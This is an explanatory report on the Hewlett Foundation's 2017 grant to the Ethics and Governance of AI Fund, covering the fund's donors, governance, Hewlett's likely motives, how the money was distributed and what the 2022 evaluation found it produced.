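# The Hewlett Foundation's 2017 grant to the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

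## How the fund was set up and what Hewlett gave

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund paid for research, teaching and public-interest work on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Five donors launched it on 10 January 2017 with pledges totaling $27 million, and it stayed active until 2022, by then called the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation pledged $1 million, one of the two smallest pledges. Hewlett is a private American foundation that has funded causes such as education, the environment and the performing arts for more than fifty years.

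The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society were the fund's anchor institutions, meaning its academic bases, and its largest grantees. The Media Lab is a research laboratory known for combining engineering with design and social science. The Berkman Klein Center studies the internet and related law and policy, and had earlier incubated Creative Commons and the Digital Public Library of America.

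The donors, including Hewlett, Knight and Hoffman, pooled their money in a single fund. A shared governing body made awards from it, so nobody can trace a particular award to a particular donor.

### Why AI ethics drew donors in 2016

The fullest account of the fund's origins comes from Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated it in 2022 for the research firm Caribou Digital at the request of the charity that held the money. They describe its beginnings in the context of several events in 2016. In May the newsroom ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation that found significant racial bias in the software risk scores American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. At the start of July the press reported the first death in a car driving on Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. In September Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft formed the Partnership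 on AI, a body for research and best practice in AI ethics. Misinformation also spread on social media around the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election.

Martin Tisné of Luminate, an organisation that grew out of Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy, told the evaluators that AI ethics was then "a very rapidly moving field that hadn't taken shape at all."

Etulain and colleagues reconstructed this history five years later, presenting the events as background without claiming that any donor gave because of them. Omidyar Network (2017) mentioned none of the five in its release announcing the fund, which described more ordinary uses of algorithms, in choosing the news people see, the loans they qualify for and the jobs they do. But the release did raise related concerns. In it, Joi Ito, then director of the Media Lab, worried about machines that amplify human bias, and Reid Hoffman listed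 criminal justice among the fields where the data and code behind decisions can be "largely invisible."

Three days after the launch, the trade publication Inside Philanthropy listed earlier gifts from other donors in *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches*. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. In 2016 the Leverhulme Trust gave $12 million to a centre at Cambridge, the Open Philanthropy Project gave $5.5 million to one at Berkeley, and the law firm K&L Gates endowed work at Carnegie Mellon with $10 million. At $27 million, the new fund was the largest pool the publication had seen for this kind of work.

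The fund also differed in focus from some earlier funding, which addressed the fear that advanced AI might one day threaten humanity as a whole. Urs Gasser, who ran the Berkman Klein Center, told The Harvard Crimson's *Get Smart* that the centre was "less focused on the longer-term risks of 'Big AI'" and more concerned with autonomous systems and algorithms that affect people's lives. The division was not strict, since the board was choosing a group of expert advisers that would include Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, according to MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics*.

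### The donors and their pledges

Two people who had made their fortunes in technology supplied most of the money. According to GeekWire's report on the launch, Reid Hoffman co-founded the professional network LinkedIn and was its executive chairman until Microsoft completed its $26 billion purchase of the company in December 2016. By July 2017 he sat on Microsoft's board. Omidyar Network is a philanthropic investment firm that backs companies and non-profit organisations. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Pam Omidyar established it in 2004.

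The John S. and James L. Knight Foundation funds journalism, the arts and the cities where the Knight brothers once published newspapers. Jim Pallotta, the fifth donor, is an investor who founded the Raptor Group.

| Donor | Pledge | Share of $27 million | Seat on the board in the launch release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman | $10 million | 37.0% | Yes |
| Omidyar Network | $10 million | 37.0% | Yes |
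| Knight Foundation | $5 million | 18.5% | Yes |
| Hewlett Foundation | $1 million | 3.7% | None given |
| Jim Pallotta | $1 million | 3.7% | None given |

Hewlett's share was therefore one dollar in every twenty-seven, or about 3.7%. Etulain and colleagues give a total of $26 million, which excludes Pallotta and would raise Hewlett's share to only about 3.8%. The founders expected the fund to grow as others joined, but the evaluators list no later donors.

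Hewlett received more recognition than the size of its contribution would suggest. MIT Media Lab's launch post credited the fund's creation to Knight, Hoffman, Omidyar Network and Hewlett. The Berkman Klein Center named the same four at the start of its announcement and included Pallotta, who had pledged the same amount as Hewlett, only under "and more". A later page by the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative also lists those four as the funders.

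Inside Philanthropy's writer thought that having institutional funders such as Knight and Hewlett alongside two prominent Silicon Valley figures could make the fund last longer and make its public-interest mission more credible than that of the Partnership on AI, which was funded entirely by industry. The writer made this prediction in the fund's first week and did not separate Hewlett's contribution to the fund's standing from that of Knight, which gave five times as much money.

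### What the fund set out to do

The founders wanted people from outside computing to have a say in how AI developed. Their release named social scientists, ethicists, philosophers, faith leaders, economists, lawyers and policymakers, and it set out five questions that the fund might take up:

- How can people convey the nuances of a field as complex as AI, in words and in processes?
- How can designers make ethical frameworks and moral values central to new technology?
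- What controls would keep AI's potential harm to society low and its benefits high?
- How can engineers and entrepreneurs stay free to innovate and profit while society stays informed and the work takes in the public interest?
- How can the field grow so that a range of groups help to build the tools and to study their social effects?

These are broad enough to admit almost any project on AI and society. Only the third concerns controls on the technology, and the fourth gives the freedom to create and profit the same weight as the public interest. None sets a target that would let a donor tell later whether the fund had worked. Etulain and colleagues found that the fund had no explicit theory of change, meaning a written account of how its grants would lead to the results it wanted, so they had to reconstruct one to evaluate the fund.

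The plans for the first year included a joint fellowship at the two anchor institutions, support for the AI Now public symposium at the Media Lab in July, and an AI theme for the 2018 round of Assembly. Assembly was a programme that brought technology professionals to Harvard for a three-week course followed by twelve weeks of joint development work. In Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*, the founders called the first year "experimental and iterative" and said that they planned no open call for applications.

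### Hewlett's grant

Hewlett turned its pledge into a grant on 7 August 2017. *The Miami Foundation* (2017), the award's entry in Hewlett's public grant records, lists a grant of $1,000,000 over 12 months. Hewlett classes the support as "General Support/Program", which means the money goes to a programme as a whole and not to one specified project within it.

The entry carries the Miami Foundation's name because that charity was the fund's fiscal sponsor, an organisation that holds and administers money for a project with no legal body of its own. The Miami Foundation works mainly to improve life in Greater Miami and had no special standing in AI, but it had long managed money for other organisations, including Knight. According to the FAQ, the founders reasoned that it could handle the day-to-day administration while the fund concentrated on research. Hewlett's other listed grants to the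 Miami Foundation support local journalism and a programme on diversity in Congress.

Hewlett's entry describes the fund as a way to reach "a shared understanding" of the ethics of AI and machine learning and their effects on society. The fund would bridge gaps among the humanities, law and governance, the social sciences, computing and engineering. It would support applied research and scholarship, promote experiments and public awareness, and encourage a "learning network" among those fields. The entry treats governance as one of these fields, and it does not mention new laws or controls on AI as results that Hewlett's million dollars should produce.

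The award came seven months after the pledge and four weeks after Omidyar Network (2017) announced the fund's first grants, worth $7.6 million, on 10 July. The fund had thus promised a good part of its money before Hewlett formally awarded its share. Neither Hewlett's entry nor the fund's announcements explain the timing.

Hewlett seems to have made only one grant to the fund. None of its other listed grants to the Miami Foundation is for the AI fund, and Etulain and colleagues, writing in the fund's last year, put Hewlett's total contribution at $1 million. The grant was for twelve months, and the fund ran for about five years.

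### Who decided where the money went

According to Omidyar Network's launch release, a governing board made up of Hoffman, Omidyar Network, Knight and the two anchor institutions had the power to distribute awards. The release names Hewlett and Pallotta only later, as further contributors.

On the same day, MIT News and the MIT Media Lab both described the board differently, as a small board "consisting of leadership from each participating foundation and institution". Read literally, this would have given Hewlett a seat, since it was a participating foundation, but the phrase could equally be a loose summary of the arrangement in the release.

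The FAQ supports the narrower version. It lists eight "principals" of the fund: Alberto Ibargüen, Knight's president; Hoffman; Pierre Omidyar; Ito and Tenzin Priyadarshi of the Media Lab; Gasser and Jonathan Zittrain of Berkman Klein; and Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland. None of them came from Hewlett. The founders promised to add people of different backgrounds and experience, but did not mention the smaller donors.

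Four of the eight principals listed in January worked for the two anchor institutions, which were about to ask for money. The two centres wrote a joint proposal in April 2017 and addressed a covering memo to the fund's principals in June. If the list had not changed, four of the memo's recipients worked for the institutions that sent it. Foundations sometimes build a programme around a chosen grantee, and the founders had never hidden that these two centres would be central to this one. But none of the launch documents sets out how the anchors' representatives would recuse themselves when the board considered their own grants.

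According to the evaluators, the fund set up a steering committee in October 2017 to advise on its processes and choice of grantees. Six of the committee's 18 members could vote. The committee hired a director, Tim Hwang, to coordinate project selection with the two anchors and oversee all the grants. The process was meant to reflect a "Silicon Valley mindset", with quick decisions and little formal procedure. Apart from the anchors' yearly grants and a single open call in 2019, the fund found its grantees through the networks of its director and the anchor institutions.

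This gave the anchor institutions considerable influence, and a critic's account supports that. In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), a former graduate researcher in Ito's group at the Media Lab wrote that "Ito and his associates" had sponsored many projects through the fund. Ito was also on the board of the Knight Foundation, one of the fund's three large donors, until he resigned from that post and from MIT in 2019 over his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to the article, the fund's first director had previously led Google's public policy work on AI.

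The writer's larger charge is that technology companies promoted talk of "ethical AI" to avoid legal limits on their products, and that academics helped them. The evidence for this is thinner where the fund is concerned. Most of the internal emails in the article are about the Partnership on AI, which the Media Lab had joined, and the writer's own group objected in them to the Partnership's position on risk scores. Ito conceded privately in the emails that the Partnership would "water down" criticism from his lab, but they do not show a company steering any of the fund's grants. The Intercept itself receives money from Omidyar, as the article discloses.

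It is uncertain whether Hewlett ever had a seat. At the launch it probably did not, since the release and the list of principals both omit it and only MIT's looser wording could include it. There is less evidence for the period after October 2017. Etulain and colleagues give the size of the steering committee but do not name its members, and neither does the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's "About" page. The committee had six votes, one more than the five parties on the original board. The extra vote may have gone to Hewlett, which had made its award two months earlier, or to Citron, or the committee may have divided its votes on some other basis.

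## Why Hewlett joined

Hewlett gave little public explanation for its pledge. Omidyar Network's launch release included statements from Alberto Ibargüen, Pierre Omidyar, Reid Hoffman, Joi Ito and Jonathan Zittrain, but none from Hewlett. It ended with short profiles of the three larger donors and the two anchor institutions, but not of Hewlett or Jim Pallotta. Neither Larry Kramer, then Hewlett's president, nor Eli Sugarman, who ran its Cyber Initiative, appears to have discussed the grant in public.

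That leaves the purpose stated in Hewlett's grant records, which closely follows the fund's wording. In the FAQ on the Knight Foundation site, the founders said they wanted to "bridge the gap" between computing and the humanities and social sciences, support applied research, advance public understanding and create networks across disciplines. All four aims also appear in Hewlett's entry. The entry therefore shows that Hewlett accepted the fund's aims, but gives little indication of why it chose to fund them.

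Hewlett may not have needed an elaborate reason to join, because the grant was small. According to ProPublica's *William & Flora Hewlett Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax filings, Hewlett spent $473 million on charitable purposes in 2017, and the AI grant was about 0.2% of that.

### The link to the Cyber Initiative

Hewlett probably made the grant as an extension of its Cyber Initiative, which ran from 2014 to 2023 and aimed to build a field of experts in cybersecurity and internet policy. The programme began with a memo to Hewlett's board, *A Proposed Cyber Initiative*, in which Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer (2014) asked for $4 million a year for five years. The money would come from a nuclear security programme that was about to end.

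They had found that intelligence officials, engineers, academics and activists rarely worked together on cybersecurity and did not share a name for it. Few people had both technical knowledge and political judgment, and most policymakers struggled to follow the technical issues. The three proposed to fund independent research and bring these groups together. They expected this to build trust and improve debate, and so create a field that could tackle problems none of the groups could handle alone.

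In November 2014 Hewlett expanded the plan with $15 million each for MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. It described the new programmes as campus-wide efforts to connect engineers with political scientists, economists, anthropologists and others. Hewlett did not ask the universities to argue for particular laws, and on its page about the initiative it calls itself "explicitly agnostic as to specific policy outcomes". Garcia and colleagues had thought it too soon to take a firm position even on the balance between security and privacy.

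The AI fund's founders made similar choices. They based the fund at two university centres, promised to support people who work across disciplines, and set out questions instead of policy demands. The two centres also ran a joint programme, Assembly, whose participants were working on cybersecurity problems when the fund launched.

So Hewlett's staff would have found the fund familiar. But this is weak evidence of why Hewlett joined, because it did not design the fund, and many donors who want to build a new field support university centres and cross-disciplinary work.

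Hewlett entered cyber policy as nearly the only funder, according to the *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), a review it commissioned from Informing Change. In the AI fund, by contrast, it was a junior partner. The Cyber Initiative also grew out of concern about attacks on computer networks, while the AI fund's founders were more concerned with bias and the everyday use of algorithms.

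Hewlett defined cyber policy broadly. Informing Change quotes an internal budget memo from November 2017, three months after the AI award, that listed internet governance, net neutrality, encryption, surveillance and privacy as parts of it. AI is not on the list, but the memo gave these topics only as examples.

The clearest sign of Sugarman's interest in AI concerns security. When Roya Pakzad asked about AI in cybersecurity in an interview, Sugarman predicted that AI and automation would "change the world in many ways" and then discussed the difficulty of detecting intruders in an organisation's network. The answer shows that Sugarman, the head of the Cyber Initiative, saw AI as relevant to that programme. Its focus on security does not show indifference to the fund's concerns, because Pakzad had asked specifically about that subject.

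### Hewlett's ties to the two anchors

Hewlett had already given MIT $15 million, but that money went to a new cybersecurity policy programme, while the AI fund's anchor was the Media Lab. Hewlett's connection to the Berkman Klein Center was smaller but closer to the people who would run the AI work.

The Hewlett Foundation's *Harvard University* entry for July 2018 records $350,000 over nine months for a Berkman Klein project on cybersecurity and the use of data for public good. The centre would bring together people from government, business, universities and civil society to rethink the role of intelligence agencies in cybersecurity. It would also develop a forum where state attorneys general could discuss law and technology. A second entry, for May 2019, adds $250,000 over 12 months for the same project.

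Both grants came after the AI award, but the 2018 entry mentions three years of earlier work, which would mean the project began in about 2015. The entry does not name the earlier funders, but it calls the centre's activity "ongoing", so Hewlett probably supported some of that work.

These entries do not establish which Hewlett programme paid for the AI grant. The programme field is blank in two copies of the AI fund entry. This does not rule out the Cyber Initiative, because the field is also blank in a copy of the 2018 Berkman Klein entry, while the 2019 entry for the same project lists "Cyber". ProPublica's summary of the 2017 tax filing gives only foundation-wide totals, so it does not show which programme paid.

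Another possible source is Hewlett's Special Projects portfolio, which the president oversees. When Hewlett appointed Sugarman to direct the portfolio in 2025, it said past uses included "collaborative grantmaking, and exploring new areas of work". A contribution to a pooled fund on AI would have fitted both.

### What Hewlett funded afterwards

Hewlett seems to have made no second grant to the AI fund, but in 2017 it extended the Cyber Initiative by five years. Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats* put the new commitment at $50 million.

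With the extension, Hewlett changed how it made grants, which may help explain why it did not repeat the AI grant. Informing Change found that Hewlett had until then spread its think-tank money across many grantees, but from 2017 chose fewer grantees and gave them larger, longer and more flexible grants. One of these grantees was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. According to Longterm Wiki's *CSET (Center for Security and Emerging Technology)*, Hewlett gave CSET's CyberAI Project $2 million in 2019 and another $3 million in 2022.

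CSET received five times as much for this project as Hewlett had given the AI fund. The grants are the best evidence that Hewlett came to treat AI as part of cyber policy. They are weaker evidence of why it gave to the AI fund, because Hewlett made the first of them two years later, for a project on AI and security.

The Cyber Initiative closed at the end of 2023, as Hewlett had planned. By then it had cost $163.6 million, including $157 million in 344 grants. The last large awards had no particular focus on AI. In March 2023 the Hewlett Foundation (2023) announced more than $20 million for cyber policy programmes at Florida A&M University, Spelman College, Florida International University and Turtle Mountain Community College, which serve mainly Black, Hispanic or Native American students.

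Informing Change judged that the initiative had a significant effect on the field. Enrolment in cyber programmes had risen at the universities Hewlett funded, and other universities had started programmes. But employers' demand for the graduates remained low, and the evaluators could not tell whether the think tanks would have enough money once Hewlett's funding ended. Their evidence came largely from interviews with grantees, Hewlett staff, its consultants and other funders, many of whom had reasons to view the initiative favourably.

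In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, Hewlett's staff called the programme "indispensable" to building the field. They admitted that they could not easily prove this and that they had also benefited from a wave of interest that had other causes.

One of the evaluation's lessons concerns pooled giving. Some people told Informing Change that Hewlett's large early grants might have discouraged other foundations by making the field seem not to need them. These people thought more funders would have joined if Hewlett had approached them as partners from the start. The AI fund would have been a useful comparison, since Hewlett joined other donors there at the outset, but the evaluation's executive summary does not mention it. The omission counts slightly against the idea that the grant was an important part of the Cyber Initiative. But $1 million would have been well under 1% of the initiative's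 grants, so the omission does not show that another programme paid.

Hewlett returned to AI on a much larger scale in February 2026, when it announced $10 million in exploratory grants on emerging technology and security. The Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, received $2.5 million from Hewlett for a "Tech Futures Lab" to anticipate strategic surprises from technologies such as AI, bioengineering and quantum computing.

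In July the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced the Emerging Technology and Security Initiative, which aims to give $100 million by 2031, a hundred times the 2017 grant. Sugarman is leading it in its first phase. The initiative has three priorities:

- defending power grids, water systems, hospitals and other essential systems against threats that use AI;
- reducing the security risks of AI and other new technologies, beginning with biotechnology and quantum computing;
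- helping American states, allied governments and others to develop rules and norms for these technologies.

The third of these, like the AI fund, concerns governance. Otherwise the programme is much closer to the Cyber Initiative, with its emphasis on threats and defences. Hewlett's announcement lists the Cyber Initiative and earlier work on nuclear security and conflict resolution as the programme's forerunners, and omits the AI fund.

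Hewlett is also running the new programme itself. Other foundations have continued to pool money for AI through initiatives such as Humanity AI, which has awarded $18 million, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*. It is unclear whether Hewlett contributes to it. Hewlett's July announcement describes a broad coalition of partners but does not mention a pooled fund.

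### Other possible motives

Hewlett may have wanted a cheap way to learn about AI. It has tended to explore a subject before committing large sums. Garcia and colleagues interviewed experts and commissioned a survey of industry practice before asking the board for cybersecurity money, and Hewlett made its 2026 exploratory grants before announcing the $100 million programme. A one-year contribution to a fund with well-informed partners would have served the same purpose.

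If that was the aim, Hewlett's staff should have followed the fund's work and used what they learned, but there is little sign that they did. Hewlett probably had no seat on the board at the launch, which would have limited what it could observe, and it waited nine years to start a programme that had AI in its remit from the start. The CSET grants could have drawn on lessons from the fund, but nothing in the public record connects them.

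Support for existing grantees is a weaker explanation. Hewlett knew MIT well and probably knew Berkman Klein, and it could expect both to receive a good share of the pool. But it did not need a pooled fund to help them. It had already given MIT $15 million directly, and a year after the AI award it gave Berkman Klein a grant for a project Hewlett had chosen. Evidence that the centres had asked Hewlett to contribute, or that Hewlett had tried to reserve its share for them, would strengthen this explanation.

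Hewlett may also have joined as a courtesy to other funders. This would explain the modest sum, the lack of any statement and the absence of a second grant. Hewlett had a reason to stay on good terms with other foundations, because it wanted them to enter cyber policy. Garcia and colleagues had made this one of the Cyber Initiative's objectives in 2014, and Kramer was still appealing for "more company on that journey" in 2018. Hewlett has also contributed to other donors' joint efforts through the Miami Foundation, including Press Forward, a pooled fund for local news. But Hewlett could also have made a small, quiet grant to test a new field, and no published letter or interview shows that Knight, Omidyar or Hoffman asked it to take part.

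The most likely explanation combines two of these motives: Hewlett wanted to make a small exploratory grant in a field close to its cyber work, and other donors had made this easier by already organising the fund. The Cyber Initiative gave Hewlett experience with this kind of project, but there is no direct evidence that it supplied the money or the idea. Knowing which programme paid for the grant would help to settle the question. If it was the Cyber Initiative, its staff probably saw AI as an extension of their field in 2017, two years before the first CSET grant. If it was Special Projects, that would suggest the grant came from Kramer's office, either out of curiosity about AI or as a favour to another donor.

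## Where the money went and what it produced

Most of the public information about the fund's spending comes from the evaluation by Etulain and colleagues. The Miami Foundation hired them in August 2021, as the money was running out, to assess what the grants had achieved and whether the results would last.

### How the evaluators worked

The evaluators read more than 200 documents from the Miami Foundation, including grantees' proposals, accounts and progress reports. They asked for 37 interviews and completed 30, of which 25 were with grantees, three with the anchor institutions and two with outside organisations that knew the fund. They also sent a survey to 37 of the 39 grantees, leaving out two they had already interviewed. Only eight replied, even after two reminders.

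The evaluation therefore depends heavily on people whose work the fund had paid for, who gave 28 of the 30 interviews and wrote many of the documents. They knew their projects best but had good reason to describe them favourably to a funder. The evaluators did not compare grantees with similar organisations that received no money, so they could not tell how much of the work would have happened anyway. They acknowledge that their examples of influence on policy came mostly from what grantees told them or what they inferred themselves, and that nobody had measured that influence.

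The evaluators used the theory of change they had reconstructed to sort the results into four groups: publications, tools and events; better-informed governments and companies; changes in policy and practice; and a community of people working on AI ethics. This helped them describe what the fund had done. But the founders had set no targets, so the evaluators had no standard for deciding whether the results were good enough for $23 million and left that judgment to the funders.

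The evaluation is more reliable on how large the grants were and which papers and tools exist, because these facts do not depend on a grantee's opinion of its own influence. Some of the figures should still be read with caution.

### From pledges to grants

Etulain and colleagues report that the fund raised $26 million of the $27 million announced and awarded $23,325,884 to 39 grantees for 42 projects. They don't explain why the $26 million excludes Pallotta's pledge or what happened to the $2.7 million that was raised but not awarded.

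The first $7.6 million, which Omidyar Network (2017) announced in July 2017, went to nine organisations. The two anchor institutions received $5.9 million (78%) to work on media and information quality, criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. Inside Philanthropy's *Don't Let the Robots Rule* said the main grantees "won't be a surprise".

The other seven shared $1.7 million. Among them, AI Now, a research group in New York, planned to study bias and data collection as AI entered services such as health care. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, would help European authorities apply the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's new privacy law. Data & Society, also in New York, would study the human labour hidden in supposedly automatic systems.

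Over its whole life the fund awarded money by three routes:

| Route | How the fund chose grantees | Awards | Total | Average award | Share of money awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor grants | Yearly grants to the two anchors | 5 | $14,482,436 | $2.9 million | 62.1% |
| Network grants | Contacts of the director and the anchors | 29 | $8,093,448 | $279,000 | 34.7% |
| AI and the News Challenge | Open call, with awards in 2019 | 7 | $750,000 | $107,000 | 3.2% |

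If Hewlett's $1 million was divided in proportion to the size of the awards and all of it reached grantees, roughly 62% went to the anchors, 35% to network grantees and 3% to winners of the open call. Of the $26 million raised, the anchors received about 56%, and about 10% is unaccounted for.

### Why the Media Lab received less than Berkman Klein

The Berkman Klein Center received $8,314,773 in three yearly grants, from 2017 to 2019. The Media Lab received $6,167,663 in two, for 2017 and 2018. Berkman Klein's total was larger only because it had an extra year of funding. The Media Lab averaged $3.1 million a year and Berkman Klein $2.8 million.

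No published source explains the difference. The scandal over Jeffrey Epstein's donations to the Media Lab is one possible reason. Joi Ito resigned as the lab's director on 7 September 2019, as MIT's then president, L. Rafael Reif, announced in *Letter regarding action on the Media Lab*. Berkman Klein's first-year grant agreement was dated 18 September 2017, so if the fund kept to a yearly cycle, it would have been deciding on third-year grants at about the time Ito left.

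But the Media Lab may simply have planned only two years of work, or it may have been slower to finish. It filed its final report on the second year in February 2020, five months after Berkman Klein filed its own. Reif's letter does not mention the fund, and the evaluators, who interviewed Ito in January 2022, do not connect the resignation to the missing year.

The scandal affected people whose work the fund supported. Before Ito resigned, Ethan Zuckerman and J. Nathan Matias said they would leave the lab over its ties to Epstein, according to Boston Magazine's *MIT Figures Say They're Leaving over the Media Lab's Ties*. Zuckerman directed the lab's Center for Civic Media, which had worked with Berkman Klein on research into online news. Matias led CivilServant, a group that runs experiments with online communities and had its own $275,000 grant from the fund. CivilServant later became the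 Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell.

There is no sign that Epstein's money entered the fund. The Intercept reported that the money went to the Media Lab and to Ito's own venture funds.

### The concentration of grants

The evaluators criticized the fund's choices mainly for being too narrow. Academic institutions received 80% of the money, and only 15% of grantees were outside the United States.

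Most of the money awarded to universities went to the anchor institutions. Universities and their research centres also received a little under half of the money that went to other grantees. Harvard benefited most, because five of its other programmes received about $1.3 million on top of Berkman Klein's grants. Harvard and MIT together received about two-thirds of everything the fund awarded.

The 15% figure probably understates the share of grantees that were foreign. It covers six organisations, two each in South America, Britain and Asia, but leaves out the University of Regina in Canada and Access Now, which Omidyar Network listed in Brussels. Including both would raise the share to about a fifth. But the foreign grantees' awards were small. The six received about 5% of the money, and all eight received about 7%.

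Some of the foreign grantees also had existing ties to the anchors. Berkman Klein had incubated the Digital Asia Hub in Hong Kong. It also worked with ITS Rio, a Brazilian institute, through a worldwide network of internet research centres. Berkman Klein Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2016–2017* says it had incubated that network in 2012. These ties made it easier to find partners abroad, but they also meant that the fund's international reach depended partly on Harvard's existing contacts.

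Another network grant went to Tim Hwang, who had directed the fund, for COGSEC, a 2021 online conference on investigating disinformation. The evaluators list $400,000 each for Hwang and the University of Texas at Austin. The individual grants on their list add up to about $340,000 more than their total, so at least one figure must be wrong. If Hwang and the university shared a single $400,000 award, the sum would be within about $60,000 of the total. The evaluators do not say whether Hwang was still director when the fund made the award, or who approved it.

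There was a reasonable case for using known networks, because the field was new and changing quickly and established centres could start work at once. An open call took much more effort. The AI and the News Challenge, which distributed 3% of the fund's awards, opened in September 2018 and drew more than 500 applications, half of them from outside the United States, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Meet the 66 finalists in the AI and the News Open Challenge* (2018). The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge* thanks 48 reviewers for helping to choose the seven winners.

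Still, the response shows that many organisations outside the fund's networks wanted to do this kind of work. Two of the seven winners were outside the United States: Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation, and Tattle, a small Indian project that builds tools for fact-checkers. That is a higher proportion than among the other grantees, though the numbers are small. The open call did not remove the risk of favouritism. One reviewer worked for the Seattle Times, which won $125,000, and the announcement mentions no rules on conflicts of interest.

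The need for speed justifies the first round better than the later ones. By 2018 the fund had a director and a steering committee, and it could have searched more widely for grantees while still supporting the anchors. Etulain and colleagues recommend that future funds survey a field before choosing grantees, and consider limiting how many grants go to one type of organisation or one country.

### Publications, tools and events

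The evaluators credit the fund with more than 250 publications. They list 256 items from 30 grantees and describe the list as a sample. It includes books and journal articles, but also fact sheets, blog posts and opinion pieces. Thirty-six items are Seattle Times articles, and 11 are recordings of talks at COGSEC. A Harvard paper on the legal accountability of AI appears twice. The list therefore contains well under 250 research publications.

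The evaluators also counted citations to a random sample of 45 academic works. The counts ranged from 0 to 985. About 31% of the works had five or fewer citations, while 33% had 100 or more. Few academic papers in any field reach 100 citations, so the most-cited third did very well. Some of the least-cited works may have been too recent to collect many citations, but the evaluators do not break down the results by age.

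Gordon Pennycook, who led the University of Regina's work on misinformation, told the evaluators that more than a dozen papers supported by the grant had received well over 2,000 citations. One, published in *Nature* in 2021, reported that people share less misinformation online when something draws their attention to accuracy. Berkman Klein and the Center for Civic Media mapped the American online media in a book, *Network Propaganda*. Berkman Klein reported that researchers in France, Germany, Spain and Colombia were using the same method.

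Grantees also built or improved 21 tools. The Media Lab's Gobo let people adjust the algorithms that filter their social media feeds, and ITS Rio's PegaBot helped Brazilians identify automated accounts. The evaluators found little information about how many people used most of the tools and often could not tell whether a tool was still active. They picked out two organisations whose products had high and lasting use: MuckRock, which helps people obtain and analyse government records, and Meedan, which makes fact-checking software for newsrooms.

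Event attendance is better documented. In 2017 Berkman Klein and ITS Rio held a three-day symposium in Rio de Janeiro on AI and inclusion, with more than 170 participants from over 40 countries. AI Now's public symposium the same year sold all 299 places and had a waiting list of 390. COGSEC attracted 874 people online. These figures measure interest in the events but not how attendees used what they learned.

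The fund's teaching reached fewer people. ITS Rio taught an online course on AI and ethics to 190 students over two rounds, and a Princeton seminar had 20. Berkman Klein and the Media Lab offered three courses on AI ethics and governance, but neither seemed to be teaching them by 2022. Berkman Klein also ran a forum on privacy, cybersecurity and AI for state attorneys general, which drew representatives from 36 offices over four meetings.

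### How much the fund added

Some of this work began before the fund had spent anything. The evaluators' list includes an article by Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain published in *The Atlantic* in October 2016, three months before the fund's launch. The Assembly programme had also already run a pilot with 16 participants. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million* said that the first grants were for "new and ongoing initiatives".

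The Moral Machine, one of the Media Lab's best-known AI projects, was also under way before the first grants. The website asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when it must choose between saving its passengers and saving pedestrians, and it had already collected 2.5 million responses when the Knight Foundation published its FAQ. The fund may have helped the researchers gather more responses and analyse them for a paper that appeared in *Nature* in November 2018, but it deserves at most part of the credit for the project and for the 115 media reports the lab counted.

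The case that the fund made a difference is stronger for a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. It began as FAT/ML, a small annual workshop at larger computing conferences. The organisers said that the fund's grant of $166,714, made through Cornell University, let them turn it into a separate conference affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists. The conference took the name ACM FAccT in 2020 and was still an important venue for AI ethics research when the evaluators wrote in 2022.

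Google, Facebook and Microsoft also sponsored the conference, according to The Intercept. The field was also growing so fast on its own that, within the first year of the grant, the organisers found it practically impossible to keep a bibliography of the research up to date, as they had planned. So the fund probably helped the conference grow sooner, but a separate conference might well have emerged without it.

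The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates how powerful institutions use technology, received $750,000, the largest grant to any organisation other than the anchors. It used the money to hire its first staff and seek other donors. By the end of the grant in April 2019, it had raised $25 million. It started publishing in 2020 and had produced hundreds of articles by 2022. The fund's grant was equal to only 3% of the amount raised. Early money can matter more than its size suggests, but the evaluators offer no evidence on whether any of the larger donors gave because the fund had already done so.

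MuckRock won $150,000 in the open call to build Sidekick, a set of machine-learning tools for sorting large collections of government documents. The evaluation gives no separate user figure for Sidekick. As evidence of Sidekick's success, the evaluators quote MuckRock's Michael Morisy, who said that the organisation had 4,000 newsrooms and 70,000 registered users. Those figures cover all of MuckRock's tools, including a public records service that existed before the grant.

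In its open call, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative asked for projects "that would otherwise not occur", and Tattle comes closest to that description. Tarunima Prabhakar, one of its founders, told the evaluators that the $100,000 grant had turned an open-source project into an organisation and let the founders leave their full-time jobs. By 2021, more than 30 researchers and journalists had asked for Tattle's data and tools.

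The Data Nutrition Project, another good candidate, began in Assembly and makes labels that describe a dataset's contents and limits, much as food labels describe ingredients. The fund then gave it $230,000 to continue independently, and a part-time team was still running it in 2022. Together, these two grants made up about 1.4% of the money the fund awarded.

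## What changed in law, government and companies

The 2022 evaluation looked for effects as well as outputs, meaning cases where a grantee's work contributed to a change in a law, a court ruling, a public body or a company. Etulain and colleagues found that ten of the 39 grantees linked their work to specific changes of this kind. Fourteen gave examples of informing officials or companies, such as by testifying to a legislature. Seven grantees, which had received $1.4 million (6% of the money), reported nothing beyond outputs.

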